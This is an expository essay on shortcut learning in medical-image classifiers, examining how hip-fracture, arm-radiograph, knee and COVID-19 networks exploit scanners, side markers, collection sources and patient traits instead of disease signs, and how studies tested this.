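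This model had little chance to learn to detect fractures from radiographs, so its AUC near 0.5 does not show that a network cannot. Principal components are chosen for how much of the variation between images they account for, and a thin break in a shrunken picture changes very few pixels. The model of scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten components. Much of the information about the bone may have been lost before the regression began, and the researchers suggest that 572 fractures were too few to learn from.

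One result in the study is also harder to explain if the model had learned only circumstances. Adding the image to the process data alone brought no gain, but adding it to the patient and process data together raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.91. In the preprint, it also raised the area under the precision-recall curve, a measure better suited to rare conditions, from 0.14 to 0.40, where guessing would give about 0.035. Perhaps the components did contain some trace of the fracture, which became useful to the regression once they no longer served as a stand-in for the scanner. Or they may have captured circumstances missing from the records. A third of the images had no department on record, and matching can balance only recorded variables.

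In practice, doctors using these programs risk counting the same evidence twice. If a program reports a high risk of fracture partly because the patient is old and came in urgently, and the doctor then raises the estimate again for age and urgency, the result is too high. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this with *naive Bayes*, a rule that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the image score with patient data this way gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. With process data included, the AUCs were 0.90 and 0.91. These losses are small, but the AUC depends only on how patients are ranked, so it would not reflect most of the harm from probabilities that are too extreme.

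### Finding the joint first

The same study repeated the matching on a second hip-fracture network, built in Adelaide. Unlike the first network, this one had the same AUC, 0.99, with randomly chosen controls and fully matched ones.

Gale, Carneiro and colleagues built this system in two stages (*Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks*, 2017). A small network first located the neck of the femur, the part of the thigh bone just below the ball of the joint. A radiologist had marked the spot on 300 cases to train it, and the box it drew covered the necessary anatomy in 97% of held-out cases. The software then cut out a square 1,024 pixels wide from a radiograph more than 3,000 pixels across. A 172-layer DenseNet classified the square and never received the rest of the image.

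Badgeley and colleagues, who included Gale, suggested that the crop may have helped, because confounders can lie at the edge of a radiograph, outside the patient. Their comparison can't show this, because the two networks differed in many other ways. The Adelaide network trained on more than twice as many images, and 12% of them showed a fracture, compared with 3% for the other network. A radiologist had corrected its labels, and it processed images at full resolution. All its test images came from the emergency department, so recognising the department could not have raised its score.

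The matching in Adelaide was also a milder test, because the researchers had fewer variables to match on and those were more weakly linked to fracture. The scanner was probably not among them. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), a later evaluation of the Adelaide system, notes that the exact scanner models were not available in the hospital's data. If the researchers could not match on scanner, they could not have balanced the variable that could best be predicted from the New York images.

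Gale and colleagues give image size, not confounding, as their reason for cropping. A crop let them feed the network a manageable image without losing detail. Other two-stage systems were built for similar reasons. Krogue, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning*, wanted to replace hand-drawn boxes with automatic ones, and found that the classifier did about equally well with either (93.4% accuracy with automatic boxes, 93.8% with manual ones). This result shows that the detector works, but it doesn't show that cropping removes a shortcut.

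Murphy, Ehrhardt and colleagues (2022) used two networks in *Machine learning outperforms clinical experts in classification of hip fractures*. The first labelled each pixel as inside or outside the hip region, and software used the labels to crop the radiograph to a rectangle about a quarter of its size. The second sorted the crops into intact hips and two types of fracture, with 92% accuracy. They cropped partly to discard areas that don't assist diagnosis, but they did not describe those areas as a source of false clues or train a network on whole images for comparison. They cited the New York study as a rival system with 85% accuracy, although always answering "no fracture" would have been right for about 97% of that study's test images.

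Jiménez-Sánchez, Kazi and colleagues (2019) compared cropped and uncropped images from a hospital in Munich in *Precise Proximal Femur Fracture Classification for Interactive Training and Surgical Planning*. They split each pelvic radiograph down the middle, so that each half showed one thigh bone, and trained one network on these halves and another on squares that experts had drawn around the top of the bone. The networks distinguished broken from unbroken bones with 83% accuracy on the halves and 93% on the squares. Accuracy was still 93% when a network, rather than experts, placed the squares.

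The researchers attribute the gain to resolution. They reduced every input to 224 by 224 pixels, so the fracture appeared larger in cropped images. But cropping also removed the border. If border shortcuts had been inflating the score on the halves, removing them would have lowered it, and the extra detail could have hidden the loss. Blanking the border without enlarging the bone would have separated the two effects, but none of these hip studies reports doing that.

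How the first stage learns where to crop also matters. The networks above learned from boxes or regions that people had marked on the anatomy. *Weakly supervised* systems train without such marks and select the regions that best predict the label. *Weakly Supervised Universal Fracture Detection in Pelvic X-rays* (2019) describes one whose first stage reached an AUC of 0.968 on whole pelvic images, against 0.962 for earlier single-stage networks. If a marker at the border predicted fractures in the training data, such a first stage could select the marker and pass it to the second stage. Training a detector to find the hip joint does not reward it for selecting the marker.

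### What a crop around the hip leaves in

Cropping tightly around the joint removes the black frame, the padding and any text printed in the corners. It also removes most side markers, but not those close to the bone, as some were in the Essen knee images. Scanner noise, sharpening and contrast remain, as they do after any crop.

Some developers dealt with contrast separately. Gale and colleagues used histogram matching during training, which gives one image the distribution of grey levels of another, and Krogue and colleagues varied the contrast of their training images. Murphy and colleagues inverted the greys in half of their training images, which would have made it much harder for a model to learn a shortcut like the one offered by the inverted Fujifilm images at Mount Sinai. These steps make grey levels a less reliable cue but leave fine grain largely unchanged.

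A test of the Adelaide network on images from Stanford suggests that cropping did not make images from different hospitals equivalent. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used 81 hip images, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, close to the 0.994 the network had reached on 400 images from Adelaide. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, it detected 75.0% of the fractures instead of 95.5%, and the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to detect nearly all of them. The scores had shifted, but they still ranked images with fractures above those without almost as well. Scanner differences that remained in the cropped images could have caused the shift, but so could a different mix of fractures, and the test doesn't establish which. It also provides little evidence about burned-in text, because the researchers excluded images with patient details in the pixels.

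Age and bone density also remain visible in the crop, since both show in the bone itself. Yamamoto, Sukegawa and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Patient Clinical Variables in Osteoporosis Classification Using Hip X-rays*, used deep learning to classify osteoporosis from hip radiographs. Thin bone raises the risk of a fracture, so a network that responds to it is using a more relevant signal than one that relies on a marker. But it still hasn't detected a fracture, and it would tend to produce false positives in frail patients who have only bruised a hip.

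Choosing suitable comparison images can balance these remaining confounders better than cropping can. Murphy and colleagues took all their classifier's intact hips from the uninjured side of patients with a fracture. Both hips were usually in the same radiograph, so they shared the same scanner, contrast, patient age and urgency of the order, as well as any unrecorded features of the patient or scan. The only confounders that could remain were differences between the two sides of the image, such as a marker beside one hip or the way the patient lay to spare the painful leg. However, the test set included only patients with a fracture, and most people sent for a hip X-ray don't have one.

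A heatmap is a weaker safeguard. In *Application of a deep learning algorithm for detection and visualization*, a radiologist compared heatmaps with the fracture site on pelvic images that the network had classified as fractured. A bright spot over the break is reassuring but, as with the pneumonia maps, it doesn't rule out that the image border also influenced the classification.

Subtle signs of a fracture are still hard to tell apart from confounders. *Invisible Yet Detected* (2025) presents PelFANet, a pelvic-fracture network that uses a segmentation model to outline the bones. After training only on visible fractures, it had an AUC of 0.93 on visible fractures and 0.87 on fractures that cannot be seen in the radiograph. It may have picked up changes in the bone too faint for people to notice, but it could also have reached these scores by learning other differences between images of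 injured and uninjured patients, such as bone density or the scanner used. Matching the uninjured patients to the injured ones on age, scanner and department would help to distinguish these explanations.

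## Side markers and initials on limb radiographs

In a study that the *American Journal of Roentgenology* published online in 2021, Paul Yi of the University of Maryland and his colleagues tested the effect of border marks on arm radiographs without changing the size of the bone. They covered the laterality markers and technicians' initials, and also tested how much a network could learn from the markers alone.

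Their images came from a public collection of 40,561 radiographs from Stanford Hospital, described in *MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017), which covers the arm from the shoulder to the fingers. Radiologists judged each examination normal or abnormal when they first read it, between 2001 and 2012. "Abnormal" is a broad category. Rajpurkar and colleagues checked the reports of 100 abnormal examinations and found fractures in 53, metal hardware such as plates and screws in 48, degenerative joint disease in 35 and other problems in 29, with some examinations in several groups.

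Yi and colleagues trained three DenseNet-121 networks, the design used in the pneumonia study, to tell normal images from abnormal ones. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, one network received the original radiographs, the second the same radiographs with a black box over the markers, and the third only the markers. The AUC was 0.844 on the original images, 0.857 with the markers covered (P = 0.02 for the difference) and 0.638 on the markers alone.

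A radiologist also inspected heatmaps of 500 test images for each network. For the network trained on original images, 89% of the heatmaps emphasised the markers. For the network trained on images with the markers covered, 91% emphasised anatomy such as the bones.

### Reading the three scores together

The markers-only network's AUC of 0.638 is well above chance, so the markers were a confounder. The network trained on original images must still have drawn most of its ability to rank the images from the anatomy, although the heatmaps suggest that it relied almost completely on the markers. Its AUC was 0.844, which a network relying mainly on markers could not have reached if the markers hold roughly as much information as the markers-only network extracted.

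A heatmap can be bright over a marker that has little effect on the ranking. Rajpurkar and colleagues used a common type called a *class activation map*, which multiplies each of the network's last feature maps by its weight and adds them up:

$$M(i,j)=\sum_k w_k f_k(i,j)$$

The network's score depends on the average of $M$ over the image, plus a constant. If a white letter adds the same amount to this average in every radiograph, training can cancel that amount by lowering the constant, and the order of the images stays the same. The heatmap will still be bright over the letter. A marker changes the AUC only if its contribution varies from image to image, which a radiologist can't judge by looking at heatmaps one at a time. Swapping markers between images measures their effect on the score more directly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports this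 experiment for chest radiographs.

(The four example heatmaps that Rajpurkar and colleagues published for their own network all highlighted the abnormality. Theirs was a different network, but four chosen examples would in any case be a poor guide to what it did on the rest of the collection.)

It is also odd that covering the markers raised the score. Recognising the hospital had improved the pneumonia network's internal score, so one might expect a network to lose a little when it loses an informative marker. A rough calculation shows how little. Assume that the scores of normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

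$$\text{AUC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad d_{\text{both}}^2=d_{\text{bones}}^2+d_{\text{markers}}^2$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second equation holds if the bones and the markers give independent evidence. An AUC of 0.857 corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.51, and 0.638 to about 0.50. Together they give 1.59, or an AUC of 0.87. So even a network that used the markers as well as possible would have gained only about 0.01, and a developer watching the internal AUC would probably not have noticed.

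The network trained on original images did not get even that. It may have learned accidental associations, such as a technician whose patients in the training data happened to include many fractures, that did not hold in the test images. The difference may also be due to chance, because Yi and colleagues trained one network per type of input, and retraining a network from a different random start usually shifts its AUC a little. A P value that compares two finished networks on the same test images doesn't account for this variation. The result is good evidence that covering the markers did no harm, but weaker evidence that it helped.

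### Why a marker might go with an abnormal arm

The markers-only score does not show which property of the markers was informative. The letter would help a classifier only if one arm was abnormal more often than the other. Initials seem more likely to be informative, because they identify a technician, and technicians work particular shifts in particular rooms. A technician who works nights beside the emergency department will X-ray many fresh fractures, while one at an orthopaedic clinic will X-ray many patients returning with plates and screws, which also count as abnormal in this collection.

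The marker may also reveal the body part, because a lead letter of fixed size appears larger in a close-up of a finger than in a radiograph of a shoulder once software has scaled both to the same number of pixels. The counts that Rajpurkar and colleagues published show how much this could help a classifier.

| Body part | Abnormal, training set | Abnormal, validation set |
|---|---|---|
| Shoulder | 52% | 49% |
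| Humerus | 46% | 50% |
| Wrist | 38% | 41% |
| Elbow | 38% | 42% |
| Finger | 34% | 47% |
| Forearm | 33% | 48% |
| Hand | 26% | 40% |

A model that ranked examinations only by the training-set rate for their body part would have an AUC of about 0.60 on the training set, most of the way from chance (0.50) to the markers-only result of 0.638. On the validation set, where the rates are more even, its AUC would be only about 0.52. Body part could therefore explain more or less of the markers-only result, depending on which images Yi and colleagues held out for testing.

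What a markers-only network learns also depends on how it was trained. Rajpurkar and colleagues had weighted the training penalty separately for each body part. If there were $A$ abnormal and $N$ normal images of the hand, for example, each abnormal image had weight $N/(A+N)$ and each normal one $A/(A+N)$. Both groups then have the same total weight, $AN/(A+N)$, so recognising a hand does not by itself reduce the penalty. A markers-only network trained this way would have had to use information in the markers other than the body part.

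The diagnoses may also have varied with the staff or the year. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) describes an expert review of the collection, which found that the radiologists had originally identified 92% of fractures and 85% of hardware but only 60% of degenerative joint disease. Presumably some radiologists recorded mild wear as normal. If that habit differed between clinics or changed over the roughly 11 years of the collection, a technician's initials could predict the radiologist's diagnosis even if they were unrelated to the state of the joint.

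Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by training a markers-only network on a single body part, or by testing it only on images from technicians whose initials did not appear in the training data.

### Whether the black box is a cue

As with the Essen knees, a black box over a marker can itself be a cue. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) analyses this problem in tests that evaluate heatmaps by deleting pixels. The shape of the deleted area can carry information about the class, and a network can reconstruct that shape exactly if every deleted pixel gets a reserved value. The air around an arm is already dark, so many of the boxes may be invisible to a person, but a network could in principle still detect a patch of uniform black inside slightly noisy air.

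A box must be much more weakly linked to an abnormal arm than to the side of a knee. A box can't carry more information than the marker it replaces, provided both are in the same place. So if the markers-only images kept every marker at its original position and size, 0.638 is a rough upper limit on what the boxes could have contributed. Training a network on the boxes alone would have given the actual figure, but Yi and colleagues' three inputs did not include boxes alone.

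The heatmaps don't rule out that the network made some use of the boxes either. With the letters gone, the heatmaps were likely to shift towards the bones whatever the network had learned, and about 45 of the 500 still did not emphasise anatomy.

Developers can make a box that covers part of a radiograph less informative. Rajpurkar and colleagues randomly mirrored their training images and rotated them by up to 30 degrees, so a network would gain nothing from learning which side of the picture a box was on, though it could still use the box's size. Developers could make size less useful by adding boxes of random size to all the training images, or by filling the covered area with a copy of the background beside it.

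### Beer, beans and the knee

Other signals cannot be removed by covering an object in the image. Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health, a hospital group in New Hampshire, showed this with an intentionally absurd task, published in *Scientific Reports* in December 2024. They trained ResNet18, a small convolutional network, on knee radiographs to predict whether the patients avoided refried beans or beer. They used over 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The images came from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a project funded by the National Institutes of Health that X-rayed patients at several clinical centres.

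Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. Some news coverage wrongly presented these figures as accuracy rates of 63% and 73%. The bean score is about the same as the score for the markers alone in the arm study. Hill and colleagues stress that these results are not due to chance. The networks found real associations in the data, but these give no medical information about beans or knees.

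The networks probably make these predictions from other facts about the patient and the scan. ZME Science reports that they identified the patient's sex with 98.7% accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2% and race with 92.1%. They could also learn the manufacturer of the X-ray machine and the year of the scan. *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis* (Koback, Hill and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported over 95% accuracy in recognising the clinical centre in the same collection, and found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between centres. A network that recognises the centre can therefore predict an outcome, or a diet, a little better than chance.

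Sex may matter more for beer. Suppose women made up 70% of the patients who avoided beer and 45% of those who drank it. A network that predicted beer drinking from sex alone would have an AUC of (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625. Much of the information about sex is presumably in the size and shape of the bones, so altering the border would not remove this shortcut.

Hill and colleagues tried to remove the differences between sites and manufacturers. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* calls these attempts only marginally successful, because the networks then learned other patterns in the data. Neither Dartmouth Health nor Health Imaging describes a comparison with the visible markers covered, so it remains unclear how much the markers contributed to the site predictions. ZME Science suggests that the placement of markers and the black patches over patient details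 might identify a site, but does not report this as a finding. The hospital's statement lists "clinical site markers" among the confounders, a phrase that could mean anything that distinguishes one site from another.

The experiment also doesn't show that networks trained to find arthritis use these signals. Hill and colleagues acknowledge that an ability to detect the site "merely establishes potential". Finding out whether a diagnostic network uses such signals requires examining the network itself, as *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) does for breast cancer. Its cancer classifier did better on images from an older scanner model than on those from a newer one at both sources studied.

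### When covering is enough

A side marker is a much easier confounder to remove than a scanner's contrast or a patient's sex, because it is small, it usually lies beside the limb, and software can find it. *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs* reports a network that distinguished L markers from R markers with an AUC of 0.999. Developers can also train a detector on existing annotations. A public collection of 20,327 children's wrist radiographs from Graz, used in *MFSD-YOLO*, has separate labels for objects including text, fractures and metal.

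Developers have to cover the whole marker, though. In the laterality study, the network correctly classified two test images whose markers were so badly cut off that the researchers had filed them as unreadable. Where a marker overlaps the limb, a box that hides all of it also hides some bone. Developers can then crop the image, as in the Essen knee study, or correct the network instead, as researchers have tried with a model that relied on the L in hand radiographs.

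A hospital may not need to cover the markers on each new image. Quinsten and colleagues removed them only from the training images, reasoning that a network trained without markers can't have learned what they mean. Their network identified the correct side on all 932 internal and 489 external test images. But telling a left knee from a right one is easy, and an unfamiliar white letter might interfere with a harder task, such as finding a hairline fracture.

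Covering a marker also requires someone to suspect it first. According to the journalist Hannah Murphy, in *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs*, Yi and colleagues recommend that developers record such features while assembling a dataset. This works for features people can see, but nobody can draw a box around a cue they can't perceive. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) contrasts laterality markers with such imperceptible cues, including those that let networks predict a patient's race.

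The gap of 0.013 between covered and uncovered images in the arm study probably understates the benefit of covering the markers outside Stanford. All of the study's images came from one hospital, so the same technicians' initials could appear in both the training and the test data. At another hospital the initials would be new, and whatever the network had learned about them would be useless or misleading. Confirming that the gap is larger elsewhere would require testing both networks on images from another hospital.

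## COVID-19 classifiers trained on merged collections

In early 2020, few researchers outside hospitals had access to radiographs of patients with COVID-19. Cohen and colleagues gathered some from figures in scientific articles and other online sources and released them as a free collection. Training a classifier also required radiographs of people without the disease, and many developers took these from older collections, such as the NIH images used in the pneumonia study. Because the positives and negatives came from different collections, any difference between the collections, at the border or elsewhere, predicted the diagnosis.

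Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington call this *worst-case confounding* in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint published in a journal in 2021. A model that used only the source of each image would then have an AUC of 1.0, by the formula for a hospital-only model, compared with 0.861 in the pneumonia study.

Most corrections for a confounder fail if it always coincides with the diagnosis. Balancing the disease rates, as Zech and colleagues did, requires sick and healthy patients from each source, and so does matching. Domain adaptation trains a network to ignore where an image came from, but if the source and the diagnosis always coincide, a network that retains no information about the source can't retain any about the diagnosis either.

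### How developers assembled the images

The most widely used merged collection was COVIDx, which combined five public repositories. In *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions*, Harkness, Hall and colleagues (2021) traced all its normal radiographs and nearly all those labelled as pneumonia to a Radiological Society of North America contest, which had drawn on the NIH collection. The COVID-19 images came from the other four repositories.

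Some of the differences were easy to see, such as the disk-shaped markers that consistently appeared in images from ActualMed, one of the COVID-19 repositories. The contest images were 1,024 pixels wide and those from another repository were 299, so resizing them all to a width in between would shrink one group and enlarge the other, which can leave different traces in each. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a later search for such traces, using networks built to detect one kind of difference at a time. Contrast and sharpness both distinguished positives from negatives in COVIDx, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

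Age was another confounder. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 studies of COVID-19 imaging and found that 16 used pneumonia images from children aged one to five as controls, often without mentioning the patients' ages. A network could do well on such data by telling children from adults. The paper also describes "Frankenstein" datasets, which combine existing datasets under a new name. The maker of one such dataset had not noticed that one component already contained another, so the same radiograph could end up in both the training and test data.

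Internal tests could not reveal whether classifiers relied on confounding signals. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images*, list 15 earlier papers on detecting COVID-19 in chest radiographs, many of which report accuracies above 90%. Fourteen tested their networks on images from the sources used for training, or on the training images themselves. The other tested its network on images from an unseen source, and the network correctly classified only 40% of the patients without COVID-19.

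### Recognising the collection from the border

Maguolo and Nanni (2020), in *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, tested whether a network could identify which collection an image came from with the lungs hidden. They used 144 frontal images from the Cohen collection, along with three collections without COVID-19: the NIH images, CheXpert from Stanford, and 5,863 children's radiographs from the website Kaggle. They scaled each image to 360 pixels on its shorter side and blacked out a square in the centre. The largest square, 300 pixels wide, left a 30-pixel strip along each of the two nearest sides. They then trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, to identify each image's collection.

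The AUCs for distinguishing the Cohen images from each of the other collections were as follows.

| Black square | NIH | CheXpert | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 pixels | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.993 |
| 270 pixels | 0.921 | 0.965 | 0.990 |
| 240 pixels, contrast evened out, top and bottom trimmed | 0.921 | 0.957 | 0.974 |

Maguolo and Nanni trimmed the images in the last run because a network might recognise a collection by the proportions of its radiographs. Their black square would have made those proportions easier to detect. They drew it before resizing each image to AlexNet's square input, so on a tall radiograph it became a wide rectangle. Trimming brought the images close to the same proportions, and the AUCs barely fell.

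These scores measure how well a classifier recognizes the collection, not how well it diagnoses disease. But when all the positives in a training set come from the Cohen collection, the two tasks are the same, and a developer would have reported an AUC of 0.92 or more as success in detecting COVID-19.

Little of this carried over to new controls in a second experiment. Maguolo and Nanni trained the network to separate the Cohen images from two of the other collections, again with the centre blacked out, and used the third as the test negatives. As far as the records allowed, they kept each doctor's uploads together in either the training or the test set, so that the network could not recognise an uploader from the training data. The AUC was 0.68 with NIH left out of training, 0.62 with CheXpert left out and 0.36 with the children left out. The network labelled nearly every test image as COVID-19.

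They suggest that the Cohen images have no common look because doctors all over the world contributed them, while each of the other collections has a distinctive look. This fits the first experiment, in which the network assigned only 88 of the 144 Cohen images to the right collection when the largest square was used. A network trained on such data may learn what the negatives look like and classify any unfamiliar image as COVID-19, which would explain why it did worse than chance on the children's radiographs.

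The strip around the black square contains side markers and text, but also shoulders, arms, the upper abdomen and perhaps the margins of the lungs. The experiment therefore doesn't separate signals outside the patient from signals inside the patient but outside the lungs.

In *Validating deep learning inference during chest X-ray classification for COVID-19 screening*, Sadre, Sundaram and colleagues (2021) retrained and tested two versions of COVID-Net on COVIDx, the dataset made for that network. Both versions sorted radiographs into normal, pneumonia and COVID-19. Their accuracies were 0.910 and 0.913 on whole images, and 0.903 and 0.913 when the researchers erased the lungs from the training and test images.

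Erasing the lungs leaves their shape visible, so Sadre and colleagues also covered them with boxes. Accuracy fell to 0.847 and 0.863, but the networks still identified 88 and 92 of the 100 COVID-19 test images, about as many as on whole radiographs (87 and 89). COVID-Net's preparation step cuts off the top 8% of every image to remove printed details, but this was evidently not enough to hide each image's source.

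Recognizing which collection an image came from can't explain the whole result. Nearly all the normal and pneumonia images came from the same contest, yet the networks still told most of them apart with the lungs covered. Patients with cloudy lungs are more often too ill to stand, so differences in position or projection may have distinguished the two groups.

### Two datasets and an external test

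DeGrave and colleagues wanted to reproduce the published classifiers and find out what information the classifiers used. Their first dataset, the web dataset, followed the common approach of combining 112,120 NIH radiographs as negatives with 408 COVID-19 images from the Cohen collection. The second, the Valencia dataset, was meant to be less confounded. Its 96,270 negatives came from PadChest, a collection from one hospital in Valencia, and its 1,596 positives came from BIMCV-COVID-19+, which covers several hospitals in the same region. The same research team had published both collections. DeGrave and colleagues left out side views and images of patients lying down.

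They trained DenseNet-121, the network used in the pneumonia study, on each dataset in turn and tested it on held-out images from that dataset and on images from the other. According to the preprint, the internal AUCs were 0.992 and 0.995, and the external ones were 0.76 and 0.70. Measured from 0.5, the networks lost about half of their advantage in one direction and about 60% in the other. (A news item from the university's Allen School (2021) describes this as accuracy falling by half, which overstates it.)

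Drawing both classes from the same region had not helped. The two Valencia collections covered different hospitals and years, which was apparently enough for a network to tell them apart. Ben Ahmed and colleagues, using other images from the same two collections, found a similar drop in AUC, from 0.96 to 0.63. When they took the positives from Hannover and the negatives from NIH, the AUC fell from 1.00 to 0.38, even though they had cropped the images to the lungs. The perfect score comes from only 30 test images, but 0.38 is well below the 0.5 or so expected of a network that had learned nothing, so this one had learned something that was misleading elsewhere.

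### From heatmaps to a swapped marker

A drop on external images doesn't identify the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues looked for it first with saliency maps, using a method called *expected gradients*. It blends a reference image gradually into the radiograph under study and records at each step how strongly the network's output responds to each pixel:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

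Here $x$ is the radiograph, $x'$ is a reference image drawn from the COVID-negative training images $D$, $\alpha$ is the position between the two, and $f$ is the network's output. The result $\phi_i$ is the share of the output credited to pixel $i$. Because the method works on input pixels, it avoids the receptive-field problem of the maps in the pneumonia study. However, if a pixel is black in both the radiograph and the reference images, the first factor is zero and the pixel gets no credit, even if the network uses it.

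The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted laterality markers, whose style differed between the positive and negative collections, and arrows and other annotations that appeared only in the Cohen collection. In one COVID-19 image the brightest areas were the two bottom corners, and in another only the diaphragm stood out. DeGrave and colleagues think the highlighted edges, diaphragm and heart outline reflect differences in projection and in how the patients stood or sat.

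Next they trained generative networks to turn negative radiographs into apparent positives and the reverse. In this method, known as CycleGAN, one network $G$ alters negative images and another, $F$, alters positive ones, while two further networks try to tell the altered images from real ones. Training penalises $G$ and $F$ whenever an image does not survive the round trip:

$$L_{\text{cycle}}=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(G(X))-X\rVert_1+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(Y))-Y\rVert_1$$

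$X$ stands for the negative images and $Y$ for the positive ones. The penalty discourages changes unrelated to the difference between the groups, so comparing an image before and after it is changed shows how the groups differ.

The generative networks made the lungs cloudier when they added COVID-19 and clearer when they removed it, as a radiologist would expect. But they also frequently added or removed markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the image borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the new class, so the alterations must have included much of what the classifiers used. Because the alterations were made together, the results don't show which ones mattered, and some may have been too faint to see.

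To isolate one feature, DeGrave and colleagues manually swapped the laterality markers between two radiographs, one with COVID-19 and one without. They measured the effect in log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network assigns to COVID-19. The table below also includes a second experiment, in which they moved a patient's shoulders, and its last column converts the log odds to probabilities.

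| Change to the image | Log odds before and after | Probability before and after (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 image gets the negative image's marker | 10.00 → 4.37 | 99.995% → 98.8% |
| Negative image gets the COVID-19 image's marker | −13.86 → −0.01 | one in a million → about 50% |
| Shoulders of a negative image moved to the top corners | −11.24 → −4.77 | 1 in 76,000 → 0.8% |

Pasting anything into a radiograph leaves a seam and might by itself change the network's output, so the researchers also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. They calculated the P value as $(r+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of random swaps and $r$ is the number that changed the output more than the marker did. The published P values of 0.001 and 0.005 imply that no random patch had a larger effect than the marker on the COVID-19 image and that four did on the COVID-19-negative image.

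Changing the marker provides better evidence than a heatmap because almost nothing else in the image changed. It shows that a network trained to detect COVID-19 used a signal outside the patient. However, the P values describe random patches within one pair of images. They don't measure how often the effect occurs in other patients or how much of the AUC depends on markers. Most random patches also don't contain a crisp white letter, so a marker from another image of the same class would have been a stricter control and shown more clearly that the marker's style mattered.

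Neither swap moved an image's score across the 50% threshold. The network still classified the COVID-19 image as positive with high confidence when it carried the other collection's marker, so the network must have had plenty of other information to use.

The position of the shoulders was one of the confounding signals. The shoulders tended to lie at the upper border in the COVID-19 images and slightly lower in the negative ones. When DeGrave and colleagues moved the collarbones and shoulders of a negative image to the top corners, the classifier's output rose more than it did for 996 of 1,000 random patches. This signal lies outside the lungs but inside the patient, and it may not come only from posture. Many Cohen images had been cropped for publication, and a tight crop also brings the shoulders closer to the border.

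### Other explanations for the drop

DeGrave and colleagues tested whether simpler models would be less prone to shortcuts than a network with many adjustable weights, and so do better at new hospitals. Neither AlexNet without prior training nor a logistic regression on 1,024 features from a DenseNet trained only on everyday photographs narrowed the gap between internal and external scores. Training the network on COVID-19 alone, instead of on COVID-19 and 14 other findings together, did not help either. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that the design of the network had limited effect, whereas changing the data had a large one.

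Differences in the labels were a more serious alternative explanation. Authors tend to publish radiographs that show a disease clearly, so the Cohen images probably contained visible signs of COVID-19. The Valencia positives were people with a positive laboratory test, some of whom may have had normal lungs. A network that had learned to detect signs of COVID-19 would miss those patients, so its AUC would fall even if it used no shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues therefore relabelled the Valencia images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The gap remained, which makes differences in the labels a much less likely explanation, though published cases may also be more severe than those in which a radiologist merely notes signs.

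A later experiment avoided the problem by reversing the sources. Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen (2022), in *Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning*, used COVIDx and a set of Valencia images that contained both positive and negative patients. They trained four networks on the positives from one collection and the negatives from the other, then tested them on the opposite combination. Each test set had 300 images per class, so the share of false alarms can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

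| Source of positives / negatives in training | Same combination in the test: positives caught | Reversed combination: positives caught | Reversed combination: negatives flagged (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valencia / COVIDx | 98–100% | 42–80% | about 95% or more |
| COVIDx / Valencia | 84–94% | 4–8% | roughly 17–45% |

The networks in the first row were trained on Valencia positives and classified nearly every Valencia negative as positive. Those in the second row were trained on Valencia negatives and missed more than nine in ten Valencia positives. Milder disease could explain some of the missed positives, but not false positives in almost every patient without the disease. The networks were sorting images mainly by collection. It is less clear how they recognised the collection, since the bias remained when Dhont and colleagues blanked out everything outside the lungs.

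### Shortcuts that an external test can miss

DeGrave and colleagues argue that even the external AUCs of 0.76 and 0.70 overstate what the Washington networks had learned about COVID-19. A shortcut inflates an external score if the network can still detect the feature in the new hospital's radiographs and the feature still correlates with the disease there.

The researchers tested the first condition by training networks to predict a patient's sex and the projection, and found that both remained easy to predict on images from the other dataset. The position of the shoulders differed between positives and negatives in the same way in both datasets, so it met the second condition too. The networks had lost about half of their performance on external images, and some of the rest presumably came from shortcuts like these. The researchers concluded that only a minority of the performance reflected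 signs of COVID-19.

The argument is sound in principle, but how much survives is a guess. Sex is a weak shortcut unless the sex ratio differs greatly between patients with and without COVID-19. If men made up 60% of the patients with COVID-19 and 50% of the others, sex alone would give an AUC of only 0.55.

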